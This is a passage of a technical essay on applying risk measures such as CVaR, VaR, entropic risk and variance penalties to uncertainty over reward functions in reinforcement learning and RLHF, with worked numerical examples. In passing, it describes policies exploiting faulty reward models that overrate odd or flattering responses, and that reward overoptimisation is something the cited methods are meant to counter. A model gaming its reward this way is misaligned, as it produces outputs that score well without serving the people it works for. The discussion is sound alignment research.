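VaR and CVaR leave the agent indifferent here, which the axiom allows. A robot that maximises either might still not water the plants, but giving any weight to the mean, as BROIL does, would make it choose Q.

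### Why developers use penalties anyway

Penalties are common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a language model on people's comparisons. *RewardUQ* describes ensembles as the predominant approach to uncertain reward models, with their variance as the measure of uncertainty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) use a variance penalty, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation, to try to stop a policy from exploiting one faulty model that gives bad responses high rewards.

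This is a good reason to distrust an unusually high score, but the rule can also penalize a response for receiving one. Suppose that five reward models all give one response a score of 1. Four of them also give a second response 1, while the fifth gives it 6. With λ = 0.5, the value that worked best when Coste and colleagues selected among finished responses, the second response scores 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0 and loses to the first, which scores 1. If the fifth model is faulty, the other four still rate the two responses equally. Distrust justifies ignoring the 6, as taking the lowest reward does, but it doesn't justify ranking the second response below the first.

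A better defence is that the variance penalty exactly equals entropic risk when rewards are Gaussian. It also can't violate unanimity in that case. If two policies' returns are jointly Gaussian and one is never lower than the other, the gap between them is constant, since a Gaussian gap with any spread would sometimes be negative. The two policies then have the same variance and receive the same penalty.

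Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance formula as a default for small ensembles, typically three to ten models, because so few scores contain little information about the distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance. They acknowledge that no distribution over those scores alone could justify a result below the lowest one.

A wider distribution could justify preferring P. A Gaussian with Q's mean and variance has a 16% chance of falling below 1, so someone who believes in that Gaussian thinks Q might be worse than P. The reward functions are then no longer unanimous, and preferring P is consistent with the axiom. Whether this is reasonable depends on why the reward models disagree. The truth may well lie outside the range of their scores if they are extrapolating to an unfamiliar kind of response, but it probably doesn't if they disagree only about how much people like watered plants.

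Saving computation is another defence, though it applies mostly to methods that avoid ensembles. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes ensembles as too computationally demanding for large language models that are still training, and instead calibrates an interval around one reward model's predictions. But a developer who already has an ensemble can calculate entropic risk from the same scores with almost no extra computation.

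### Penalties as bounds on error

Some penalties express no attitude to risk at all. They come from statistics, where a lower confidence bound is a number that the true value will probably exceed. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, derive such a bound from a single reward model. Let e be the list of features in the model's last layer for a given prompt and response, and let M be a matrix that summarises these features across the training data. Under strong assumptions, including an infinitely wide network, the error in the predicted reward is very likely to be at most

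b√(eᵀM⁻¹e)

plus a constant, where b depends on the data and the desired confidence. The bound is wide for responses unlike those in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues penalize the policy as a whole instead of subtracting this bound from each response's reward. They use the reward function in the confidence region that gives the policy the smallest advantage over a set of reference responses. That advantage equals the policy's estimated advantage minus b√(gᵀM⁻¹g), where g is the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of the reference responses.

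That respects unanimity, despite looking like a standard-deviation penalty, because it equals the policy's lowest advantage over a set of reward functions. If Q does at least as well as P under every reward function in the set, its lowest advantage is at least as high too. Subtracting one standard deviation from Q's mean is also harmless, since it gives 1, Q's actual worst return. With a larger multiplier, the score corresponds to a reward function that isn't among the candidates.

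### Pessimistic best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling generates N responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grows, the selected response is increasingly likely to be an odd one that the reward model scores too highly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, counter this by penalizing unfamiliar responses.

They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features, using ordinary responses from the same language model. The network predicts poorly on responses unlike those it has seen, so the penalty is its squared prediction error, α(x, y), for prompt x and response y. The method selects the response with the highest value of

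r(x, y) − λα(x, y).

In the tests, Llama-3.2-3B generated up to 512 responses per question, and a response counted as good only if its final answer was correct. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. MATH-500 has harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N, followed by the percentage at N = 512.

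| Test | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty helped on every test, but accuracy on GSM8K still fell 1.5 points from its peak, contrary to the paper's claim that it kept improving with N. In a separate GSM8K comparison of penalty weights, accuracy at N = 512 rose from 71.2% without a penalty to 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. It was 79.8% when selection ignored the reward. When the network predicted random features instead of the reward model's own, the best accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9%.

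If the reward model's predictions are the only candidate reward function, the candidates are always unanimous, and the method violates monotonicity whenever its penalty reverses the model's ranking. The results show why the method shouldn't be judged against that candidate alone. On BigBench-Hard, selecting by reward alone was right 1.7% of the time at N = 512, so a high reward was often a sign of a bad answer. In one GSM8K example, the reward model ranked a wordy, incorrect answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The penalty made up for the lack of candidate reward functions that would have rated such answers poorly.

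The same assumption is explicit in the paper's theory, where the learned reward is accurate for some features of a response and may be arbitrarily wrong about the rest, which don't affect the true reward. Under this assumption and further simplifying conditions, the penalised method beats ordinary best-of-N.

These results support caution about unfamiliar responses, but they don't support using variance to measure risk, because α is a prediction error, not a spread across candidate reward functions. α is also not a calibrated bound. A correct answer in an unusual format would also be penalised, and the maths tests may understate this problem because they reward familiar methods and a fixed answer format.

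### When the violation matters, and how to repair it

With λ = 0.5, raising any reward that is already more than 1 point above the average lowers a variance-penalized score. The ten reward models that Banerjee and colleagues trained had a typical standard deviation of about 2 points on chat responses. If their scores were roughly Gaussian, about 31% would be above that limit. At β = 0.1, the formula from Hahami and colleagues gives λ = 5, which reduces the limit to 0.1 points.

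Passing the limit changes a decision only if the options differ enough in their high returns. The danger is greatest for harmless extras, such as watering the plants, that matter a lot under some reward functions and not at all under others. It is smaller when the reward functions differ mainly in how low a return they give a policy, as they do for Bold.

One repair is to penalise only shortfalls below the mean. The standard semideviation is the square root of the average squared shortfall, where returns above the mean count as having zero shortfall. Subtracting k times the semideviation from the mean gives a score that respects unanimity for k between 0 and 1. If some returns rise and none fall, lifting the mean by m, no shortfall can grow by more than m, so the penalty grows by at most km, which is no more than the gain in the mean.

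Another repair stops the penalised score from falling below the lowest return in the ensemble. This is easy to add, but the next table shows that it does not fully solve the problem. Each column is a profile with two equally likely returns. Each profile is at least as good as the one to its left under both reward functions, so a score that respects unanimity should never fall from left to right. The variance scores use λ = 1, and the semideviation uses k = 1.

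| Score | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 5) | (1, 10) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean − variance | 1 | 1.25 | −1 | −14.75 |
| Same, but never below the lowest return | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean − semideviation | 1 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 2.32 |
| Mean − variance, high returns capped | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Same, with a minimum weight of one half | 1 | 1.31 | 2.06 | 3.31 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 2 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

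Maccheroni and co-authors proposed the capped version as a repair in 2009. It lowers high returns until none is more than 1/(2λ) above the new mean, then applies the usual formula. For Q, this lowers the 5 to 2. Černý and colleagues describe it as setting aside a surplus before scoring the rest.

Wang and colleagues object that the cap gives (1, 2) and (1, 10) the same score, although anyone would choose the second. To fix this, they start from a dual form of the variance penalty, in which an adversary reweights the reward functions, subject to a penalty, and may use negative weights. Ruling out negative weights gives the capped score. Requiring every reward function to keep a minimum share of its original probability, here one half, makes the score rise whenever any return rises. BROIL's weight on the mean has the same effect.

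All these repairs assume that the agent scores whole policies. Suppose there are two prompts and two equally likely reward functions, R1 and R2. An ambitious response to the first prompt earns 10 under R1 and 0 under R2, and an ambitious response to the second earns 0 under R1 and 10 under R2. A dull response to either prompt earns 4 under both reward functions. Two ambitious responses earn 10 in total under either reward function, and two dull ones earn 8. But each ambitious response is below 4 on every score in the table, so an agent that scores responses separately picks the dull one twice and does worse under both reward functions. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation scores responses separately, and so does taking the lowest reward in the ensemble for each response. The whole-policy minimum that Zhang and colleagues use avoids this mistake because it holds one reward function fixed across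 all the prompts.

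## Should hedging between reward functions count as safer?

In finance, subadditivity means that combining two positions creates no extra risk. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall* (another name for CVaR), explain that this matters to regulators because, under a subadditive measure, if each branch of a bank holds enough capital for its own risk, the whole bank does too.

VaR gives no such assurance, as an earlier example with two bonds showed. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, 2001) describes another pair of bonds, issued by rival companies that never default together. Each bond pays 70 with probability 3%, 90 with probability 2% and 100 otherwise, for an average of 98.9. The table gives the loss relative to the average at a tail level of 5%.

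| Measure | One bond | Two bonds, measured separately and added | Two bonds, measured together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VaR | 8.9 | 17.8 | 27.8 |
| CVaR | 20.9 | 41.8 | 27.8 |

A single bond's 3% chance of paying only 70 is too small to affect VaR at 5%, but the 6% chance that one of the pair does so is large enough. An investor who minimises VaR would therefore put everything into one bond. CVaR includes the payment of 70 in both cases, and the pair's CVaR is lower than the sum of the two bonds' CVaRs because the bonds can't both default.

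### From portfolios to policies

An agent can toss a coin to choose between two policies, and its return profile is then the average of theirs. It can't add the policies together as an investor adds two bonds. With γ = 0.9, every policy's discounted visits add up to 10, so no policy's occupancy vector is the sum of two others. The relevant part of subadditivity is therefore convexity, which requires a mixture to score at least as high as the average of the separate scores.

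Suppose there are ten equally likely reward functions and two policies, P and Q, that fail under different ones.

| Policy | Under R1 and R2 | Under R3 and R4 | Under R5 to R10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Q | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Even mixture | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Mixing the policies leaves the mean at 6 and raises the worst return from −10 to 0. Most cautious scores rise, but VaR falls.

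| Score | P or Q alone | Even mixture |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean | 6 | 6 |
| VaR, α = 0.2 | 10 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | −10 | 0 |
| Spectral (dual power, n = 2) | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Entropic, θ = 0.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 |

VaR and CVaR rank P and the mixture differently because VaR depends on how many reward functions give a low return, while CVaR depends on how low the returns are. P's failures have a total probability of 20%, exactly the share that VaR excludes. The mixture's failures are much milder, but their total probability is 40%, so VaR doesn't exclude them all.

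If the agent follows P with probability t, its VaR is |20t − 10| and its CVaR is −|20t − 10|. The even mixture is therefore the worst choice under VaR and the best under CVaR. VaR also has two peaks, at pure P and pure Q, so an optimiser that improves the policy in small steps ends up at the nearer one. Acerbi and Tasche value subadditivity partly because it rules out such false optima.

Exactly 20% of P's returns are below 10, so the quantile is ambiguous, and these VaR scores use its upper end. At α = 0.25 the quantile is unambiguous, and VaR still falls from 10 to 0.

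Acerbi and Tasche give a short argument for why CVaR never penalises a hedge. The mixture's worst two returns come from two particular reward functions. P's average return under those two can't be lower than its average under its own worst two, and the same is true of Q. The mixture's tail average is therefore at least the mean of the two policies' tail averages. The argument doesn't work for VaR, because VaR uses a single return from each profile rather than an average.

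### Does one coin toss hedge anything?

The even mixture's return of 0 under R1 is an average. The agent tosses a coin once, then follows either P and earns −10 or Q and earns 10. Failure is less likely under R1 and R2 than it is with P alone, but it becomes possible under R3 and R4. Before the toss, the overall chance of earning −10 is ½ × 20% + ½ × 20% = 20%, the same as for P or Q alone, so the mixture is no safer for someone who cares only about the overall chance of failure.

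Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, study when randomising can reduce risk. They first treat the coin toss that picks between two choices as one more source of uncertainty, and apply the risk measure to the final outcome. They prove that tossing the coin is then never better than taking the better choice under the mean, VaR, CVaR, any spectral measure or entropic risk. For CVaR, the proof uses the formula with a target σ. Each policy alone can have its own best target, but a coin toss has to use the same target for both, so it can't score above the average of their separate scores.

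Choosing between two options by coin toss can even give a worse CVaR than choosing either one outright. In an example from Delage and colleagues, one option always returns −1, while another returns 0 with probability 0.75 and −2 otherwise. Each has a CVaR of −1 at α = 0.5, but a fair coin toss between them has a CVaR of −1.25.

Under some other measures, a random choice between options can have a lower risk than any single option. In another of their examples, a manager must choose one of five projects and defines risk as the average squared shortfall below the mean, minus the mean. The best single project has a risk of −0.53, but a lottery between two of the others has a risk of −0.69. The same can happen with the standard semideviation, one of the fixes for variance penalties, and with a coherent measure that takes the worse of two spectral scores. *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes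 through a Distributional Lens* (2022) gives an example in which two actions each have a risk of 1.4 but a fair coin toss between them has a risk of 1.2.

Randomising between choices can count as safer when the probabilities themselves are unknown. Delage and colleagues describe an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. A player names a colour, then loses $1 if the ball drawn has that colour and wins $1 otherwise. Every ball might be the colour named, so a player who plans for the worst mixture values each choice at −$1. If the player picks a colour by tossing a fair coin, the average winnings are zero whatever is in the urn. Delage and colleagues prove more generally that, for any measure that is ambiguity-averse in this way and meets a mild continuity condition, there is a decision problem in which randomising beats every fixed choice.

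Which case applies to reward functions depends on the reason for using CVaR. In CVaR's dual form, an adversary can multiply each probability by up to 1/α, which is 5 here. If the coin counts as part of the outcome, each of the 20 combinations of reward function and coin side has probability 5%. The adversary can put 25% on each of the four combinations that lose, which gives a score of −10. If the adversary can change only the probabilities of the reward functions, the coin stays fair and the score is 0.

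If CVaR is a safeguard against wrong probabilities, tossing a coin to hedge between reward functions should count as safer, because an agent has good reason to distrust its reward distribution but little reason to distrust a coin. The hedge should not count if CVaR expresses a dislike of ending up with a bad result, since the toss leaves the chance of a bad result unchanged. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) draws a similar distinction between randomising, which replaces ambiguity with chance, and diversifying, which secures part of the payoff itself. A return profile treats both the same because it averages over chance before any caution applies.

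The difference shrinks when the agent repeats the choice. Suppose it has many separate tasks, all with the same correct reward function, and tosses a new coin for each. Even when the coin tosses count as part of the outcome, the CVaR of its average return per task rises from −10 with one task to −5 with two, about −2.5 with ten and about −0.8 with 100. If it alternates between P and Q instead, the CVaR is 0 after any even number of tasks. The agent is then diversifying in the ordinary sense. The hedge protects least in a single, irreversible decision, where caution matters most.

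### After the coin has landed

An agent may also no longer want to follow a randomised plan once it sees the result of the toss. In the project example, the lottery sometimes picks a project with a risk of 1.13, and the manager would then rather choose the one with a risk of −0.53.

The same happens with P and Q. If the agent can also choose a third policy that earns −5 under every reward function, it first tosses the coin, because the even mixture has a CVaR of 0 and the third policy has a CVaR of −5. If the coin selects P, which has a CVaR of −10 on its own, the agent prefers to toss again, and it would do so after every toss. If it can toss only once, it switches to the third policy. It then earns −5 whatever the correct reward function is, while following the policy selected by the coin would have earned at least 0 on average under each one.

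Delage and colleagues suggest ways to make people keep to a randomised plan, such as having a third party carry it out or agreeing to pay a penalty for deviating. Developers can build the randomness into a trained policy that doesn't score its options again, but an agent that replans may still deviate. Delage and colleagues accept that some people will reject any measure that rewards randomising because of this inconsistency. They reply that such measures are widely used, and that people who use them but never randomise may be giving up performance.

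### Scoring each response or the whole policy

For language models, the same issue determines whether the risk measure should be applied to each response or to the whole policy. Suppose P and Q are two responses to a prompt, and the model gives each half the time. A developer who calculates the CVaR of each response across the ensemble and then averages the two values gets −10. Averaging the two responses' rewards under each reward function first, and then calculating the CVaR across the ensemble, gives 0.

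For any concave score U, the difference always has the same sign. If the policy gives response y with probability π(y), and X_y is that response's list of rewards across the reward functions, then

U(Σ π(y) X_y) ≥ Σ π(y) U(X_y).

CVaR, spectral scores, entropic risk and the lowest reward are all concave. By Jensen's inequality, which extends concavity from two responses to many, scoring each response separately and averaging the scores is at least as pessimistic as scoring the whole policy. The two are equal for the mean, and for any spectral score if the same reward functions are bad for every response. VaR isn't concave, so averaging can be less pessimistic. Here, each response has a VaR of 10, so the average is 10, but the whole policy has a VaR of 0.

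Separate scores can also lead to a worse policy, as in the earlier example of ambitious and dull responses. Their average is linear in the policy's probabilities, so a mixture can never score higher than the best single response, however well it hedges. (A penalty for moving away from the reference policy may still keep some variety.)

In practice, most of the hedging in a language model is between prompts, because a mistake about one answer need not extend to others. Suppose each response's reward has a standard deviation of σ across reward functions, and the rewards of any two responses to different prompts have a correlation of ρ. The average reward over n prompts then has a standard deviation of

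σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ = 2, CVaR at 5% subtracts about 4.1 points from the mean of each response scored separately. Applying it to a policy's average reward over 1,000 prompts subtracts an amount that depends on ρ, the correlation between reward errors on different prompts. The penalty is 4.1 points if ρ = 1, about 2.1 if ρ = 0.25, and only 0.1 if ρ = 0. Scoring the whole policy therefore mainly penalises errors that many answers share, such as a tendency to overrate flattery, while scoring responses separately penalises isolated errors just as heavily.

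Most of the language-model methods described so far score responses separately, although the adversarial method of Zhang and colleagues does not. Separate scoring is popular partly because it turns an ensemble into a single adjusted reward, which standard training software can use directly. Scoring the whole policy takes little extra computation, because a developer can average each reward model's scores over a batch of responses and train on the models in the tail, much as PG-BROIL does. The batch must be large enough to represent the policy, since using a batch of one is the same as scoring responses separately.

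Separate scores can also be defended on principle, because a person who receives a dangerous answer isn't helped by good answers to other people, and an average over prompts can hide that danger. Defenders of whole-policy scoring can reply that a correct reward function would already give the dangerous answer a very low reward. This reply is less convincing if developers cap the rewards or if such answers were rare in the reward models' training data. A separate limit on the worst individual responses would then address the problem more directly than extra caution applied to every response.

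### The dispute over subadditivity

Acerbi and Tasche hold the strictest view. They refuse to call a measure that fails one of the four axioms a risk measure, and compare using such a measure to measuring temperature with a barometer. They are open to other sets of axioms but believe no sensible set could allow violations of subadditivity.

Kou and Peng start from axioms that don't require hedging to count as safer. Under their main axiom, mixing two positions with the same third position in the same proportions doesn't change which is less risky, provided that all three are comonotone, meaning that they rise and fall together. P and Q fail under different reward functions, so the axiom doesn't determine whether mixing them reduces risk. When Kou and Peng add a condition about checking forecasts, the only measures left are the mean and the median shortfall.

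The median shortfall is a VaR, so it can also penalise a hedge. Taken over the worst 40% of reward functions, it equals VaR at α = 0.2, which ranks P above the mixture. Taken over the worst 20%, it equals VaR at α = 0.1, which ranks the mixture first, at 0 compared with −10.

One can also defend VaR while accepting that hedging should count, on the grounds that VaR rarely violates subadditivity. Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity Re–Examined*, conclude that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, so coherence alone is no reason to choose a more complicated measure. The final version of that work, *Fat Tails, VaR and Subadditivity* (2012), considers losses with fat tails, where the probability of a loss larger than x shrinks roughly like x^(−a). It proves that if a is greater than 1, VaR is subadditive far enough into the tail, even if the losses are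 related, as long as they don't move in perfect proportion.

In the simplest case, there are two independent losses of the same kind. Deep in the tail, the VaR of the pair is about 2^(1/a − 1) times the sum of the separate VaRs. With a = 2 the factor is about 0.71, so diversifying helps. At a = 1 the factor reaches 1 and the average loss becomes infinite. In Tasche's example at this boundary, VaR fails subadditivity at every level. At the 1% tail level, each loss has a VaR of 98, but the pair has a VaR of about 203. CVaR does not help in such cases, because the average of the tail is also infinite.

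This defence is weaker for reward functions, because an ensemble of ten reward models has no long tail. With N equally likely reward functions, VaR is guaranteed to respect hedging only when α is below 1/N, where it becomes the worst case. For any α from 1/N up to one half, two policies like P and Q can each fail under as many reward functions as VaR ignores.

VaR estimates from small samples can violate subadditivity even where the true VaR satisfies it. Daníelsson and colleagues give an example in which two dice are thrown five times. The second-lowest results are 3 for one die and 4 for the other, but only 6 for their total, although VaR for the total of two fair dice is subadditive at low levels. In their simulations, fitting a smooth curve to the tail removed most such violations. This requires knowing the tail's approximate shape, and ten reward models give little information about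 it.

The finance results also concern returns that nobody designed to exploit VaR. An agent that maximises VaR searches for policies whose failures are just unlikely enough for VaR to ignore, so violations that are rare among shares and bonds could be common among the policies it chooses.

Someone can reject subadditivity and still accept convexity. Subadditivity implies that doubling a position at most doubles its risk, which may be wrong if, for instance, one large loss is harder to survive than two small ones at different times. This objection doesn't apply to convexity, which compares a mixture with policies of the same size. Entropic risk, for example, is convex and rewards hedging, but it can more than double when a position doubles.

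## What if the reward functions share no zero and no unit?

Computing a cautious score requires comparing returns across reward functions to find which functions belong in the tail. Such comparisons assume that a return of 0 means the same thing under each function. Often the evidence about a reward function doesn't determine its zero, and sometimes it doesn't determine its unit either.

Suppose an agent has two equally likely reward functions, R1 and R2, and two policies, A and B. The table shows what happens when we add 10 to every return under R1.

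| | A | B | A after the change | B after the change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Return under R1 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Return under R2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Worst return | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 2 | 6.5 | 7 |

The worst-case rule picks B before the change and A after it, even though B is better than A by 2 under R1 in both cases. Both means rise by 5, so B's mean is still higher by 0.5.

Translation invariance doesn't prevent this, because it covers only a constant that is the same under every reward function. If we add a different constant cᵢ under each Rᵢ, every policy's mean still rises by the same amount, Σ pᵢcᵢ, but the constants can change which returns are in the tail. In the running example, adding 50 to every policy's return under R10 raises Bold's CVaR at α = 0.2 from −14 to 11. Middling then scores 4.5 and Steady 4, so the agent switches from Steady to Bold, even though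 Bold is still 44 points worse than Steady if R10 is correct.

Under entropic risk, adding a constant cᵢ to reward function i affects the ranking in the same way as multiplying its probability pᵢ by exp(−θcᵢ), because exp(−θ(Xᵢ + cᵢ)) equals exp(−θcᵢ) exp(−θXᵢ). At θ = 0.1, adding 10 to a reward function reduces its weight to about 37% of what it was.

A law-invariant score can't be both cautious and unaffected by these constants. If two reward functions are equally likely, it must give the profiles (10, 0) and (0, 10) the same score. Subtracting 10 from every return under the first reward function turns them into (0, 0) and (−10, 10). If this left the ranking unchanged, the agent would be indifferent between a certain zero and an even gamble on 10 or −10, but a cautious agent prefers the certain zero.

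### Why the evidence leaves the zero open

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person's choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding a constant C(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x therefore leaves the fit to the data unchanged. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) warn that if the reward models in an ensemble have different constants, the lowest or median reward across the ensemble is "meaningless".

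The paper's remedy is a small training penalty on the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻), where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the other. For any given gap between the two rewards, the penalty is smallest when they are equal and opposite, so zero becomes their midpoint. The paper's formula adds this term to an objective that training maximises, so the term needs a minus sign. The penalty applies only to training prompts, and the models' zeros may still differ on new ones. Reward models that learn from ratings of single responses, such as toxicity labels, don't have the problem of an arbitrary zero.

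Differences in level explain much of the disagreement among the ten reward models that Banerjee and colleagues trained. If the scores for accepted and rejected responses vary equally, the variances they report imply that the two scores have a correlation of about 0.99 on reasoning prompts and 0.72 on chat prompts. On reasoning prompts, a penalty on the raw variance would therefore mostly penalize differences in level.

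Demonstrations leave a similar gap. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study which changes to a reward function different kinds of evidence can't detect. One of these is potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run, the discounted additions are

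[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

because every term except the first Φ(s₀) cancels. A policy doesn't choose its starting state, so potential shaping adds the same constant to every policy's expected return.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that when the demonstrator makes mistakes in the way Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes, demonstrations can rule out all but two kinds of change to the reward function. One is potential shaping. The other moves reward between an action's possible results without changing the action's average reward, so it does not affect a return profile in the same environment. Even unlimited demonstrations therefore leave one free constant for each candidate reward function, and the prior has to supply it.

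Skalse and colleagues point out that this kind of ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Potential shaping is harmless for an agent that plans with a single reward function, since it never changes which policy is best. But it can change the choice of an agent that applies a cautious score to several reward functions, because each candidate can have its own Φ.

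### Scoring the difference from a baseline

The usual repair is to choose a baseline policy and score how much better or worse each policy does. If the baseline earns Bᵢ under Rᵢ, the agent applies its risk measure to the differences Xᵢ − Bᵢ. Adding cᵢ to every return under Rᵢ then changes nothing, because

(Xᵢ + cᵢ) − (Bᵢ + cᵢ) = Xᵢ − Bᵢ.

Suppose the baseline earns 1 under both R1 and R2. Policy A's differences from the baseline are −1 and 2, and policy B's are 1 and 1, so the worst-case rule picks B. If we add 10 to R1, the baseline earns 11 there and the differences don't change, so the rule still picks B. An agent that maximises the mean doesn't need a baseline, because subtracting the baseline's reward changes every policy's mean by the same amount.

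Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues met this problem in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) while trying to make robots cautious about badly written reward functions. Their robot treats the reward function that a designer wrote for certain environments as evidence of what the designer wants. It gives a candidate reward function more probability if the written one leads to behaviour in those environments that scores highly under the candidate.

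Their test was a grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test map also contained 5% lava. Any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot remained uncertain about that reward. It drew a sample of reward functions from its posterior and chose the path with the highest worst-case return across the sample. In the simple versions of the test, where the robot could identify each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava.

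The return in Lavaland is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells on a path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the features in training leaves the robot's beliefs unchanged, but they note that a similar shift can change its worst-case plan. For example, subtracting the second of two actions' features from both gives that action a return of zero under every reward function. The robot then chooses the first action only if it is better under all of them. They conclude that "Rewards need a reference point" and compare three:

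- **The starting state.** If it is worth zero under every reward function, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.
- **Behaviour in training.** The robot defaults to paths whose features resemble what it would have met in training.
- **All the available paths.** The reference is log Σ exp(return), summed over every path, which is a smoothed version of the best return available.

The training baseline worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps resembled the training map, and they expect the right baseline to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, still lists comparison with baseline features as one of several ways to plan cautiously.

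Whether the worst reward function was chosen at each step or once for the whole path mattered more than the baseline. Choosing it separately at each step was much more robust, even though this is more pessimistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that the whole-path version did worse because their sample of reward functions was too small. That version works only if a single sampled function penalizes every type of terrain heavily enough.

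For language models, the obvious baseline is the reference policy that training starts from. Banerjee and colleagues' chance constraint depends only on the difference between the trained policy and this baseline. Each policy's response probabilities add up to one for each prompt, so C(x) cancels. Zhang and colleagues' adversarial method also removes the constants, by comparing the policy with a set of reference responses.

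*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline without training a reward model. The method trains several copies of a language model on separate parts of a set of human comparisons. Each trained policy π implies a reward of β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] for a response y to a prompt x, where π₀ is the reference policy, plus an unknown constant for the prompt. The method subtracts each copy's average implied reward for responses to the same prompt in the rest of the data, then takes the lowest result across the copies. The baseline is therefore a typical response in the dataset. The paper's theory covers a finite list of prompts, and a new prompt has no recorded responses to average.

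### The baseline decides what counts as safe

In the grid test by Brown and colleagues, BROIL's pure CVaR policy stopped crossing a red cell once they subtracted the demonstrator's return from the policy's. A simplified example with no discounting shows why. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and the agent can take a shortcut through a red cell or a detour through white ones.

| Route | White costs 10, red costs 12 | White costs 1, red costs 20 |
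|---|---:|---:|
| Shortcut: 2 white, 1 red | −32 | −22 |
| Detour: 5 white | −50 | −5 |
| Demonstrator: 4 white | −40 | −4 |

Without a baseline, both routes score worse under the first reward function, and the agent takes the shortcut because it visits fewer cells. Relative to the demonstrator, the shortcut scores 8 under the first reward function and −18 under the second, while the detour scores −10 and −1, so the agent takes the detour. Subtracting the demonstrator's return removes most of the penalty for white cells, which the demonstrator also incurred, so the main danger is that red cells are much worse than white ones. The mean slightly favours the shortcut with or without the baseline.

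Brown and colleagues don't claim that one version is always better. They cite work showing that a comparison makes more sense when a good baseline is available, and they used plain returns in their factory example because it had no demonstrator. Their baseline also describes only where the demonstrator went, so it gives little information about how a competent person would leave the top right of the grid.

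The choice of baseline can determine which policy has the highest CVaR. The table gives the CVaR at α = 0.2 of the differences from each baseline for the three policies in the running example. In the last row, the baseline for each reward function is the best of the three policies under that function.

| Baseline | Bold | Middling | Steady |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | −14 | −1 | 4 |
| Bold | 0 | −7.5 | −8 |
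| Middling | −16.5 | 0 | −4 |
| Steady | −18 | −5 | 0 |
| Best for each reward function | −22 | −9 | −8 |

Bold and Steady each win when used as the baseline. The baseline always scores zero, and another policy can beat it only if that policy's average gain over the worst fifth of the reward functions is positive. If Bold is already in use, replacing it with Steady looks risky because Steady earns 8 less under nine of the ten reward functions. Bold's disaster under R10 no longer counts against it. For the same reason, a language model scored against its reference policy is not penalized for dangerous behavior that the reference policy already had.

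Measuring each policy's shortfall from the best available one, usually called regret, avoids favouring the status quo. But it makes the choice depend on options that the agent rejects. For policies A and B in the first table, the largest regret is 2 for A and 1 for B, so the agent picks B. If a third policy that earns −10 under R1 and 10 under R2 becomes available, the largest regrets become 7 for A, 8 for B and 12 for the new policy, so the agent switches to A. The log-sum reference from inverse reward design has the same weakness, since it depends on which paths are available.

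A fixed baseline is easiest to defend when people would accept it as a fallback, such as having a robot stop and wait. But stopping is a poor fallback for a car on a motorway, so "do nothing" is not always a suitable baseline.

### Changing a unit changes even the mean

A baseline fixes the zero but not the unit. In the first table, multiplying every return under R2 by 3 changes no preference within R2, but it raises A's mean to 4.5 and B's only to 4, so an agent that maximises the mean now prefers A. For this agent, multiplying a reward function by k has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying its probability by k. A reward function that happens to use large numbers therefore gets more influence than its probability justifies. Harsanyi's argument for a weighted average of the returns doesn't solve this problem either, because it doesn't determine the weights.

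Rescaling the reward functions separately can change how a risk measure ranks policies, even if the measure is positively homogeneous, because that property applies only when every reward function is multiplied by the same factor. With entropic risk, even a common factor can change the ranking unless the designer adjusts θ.

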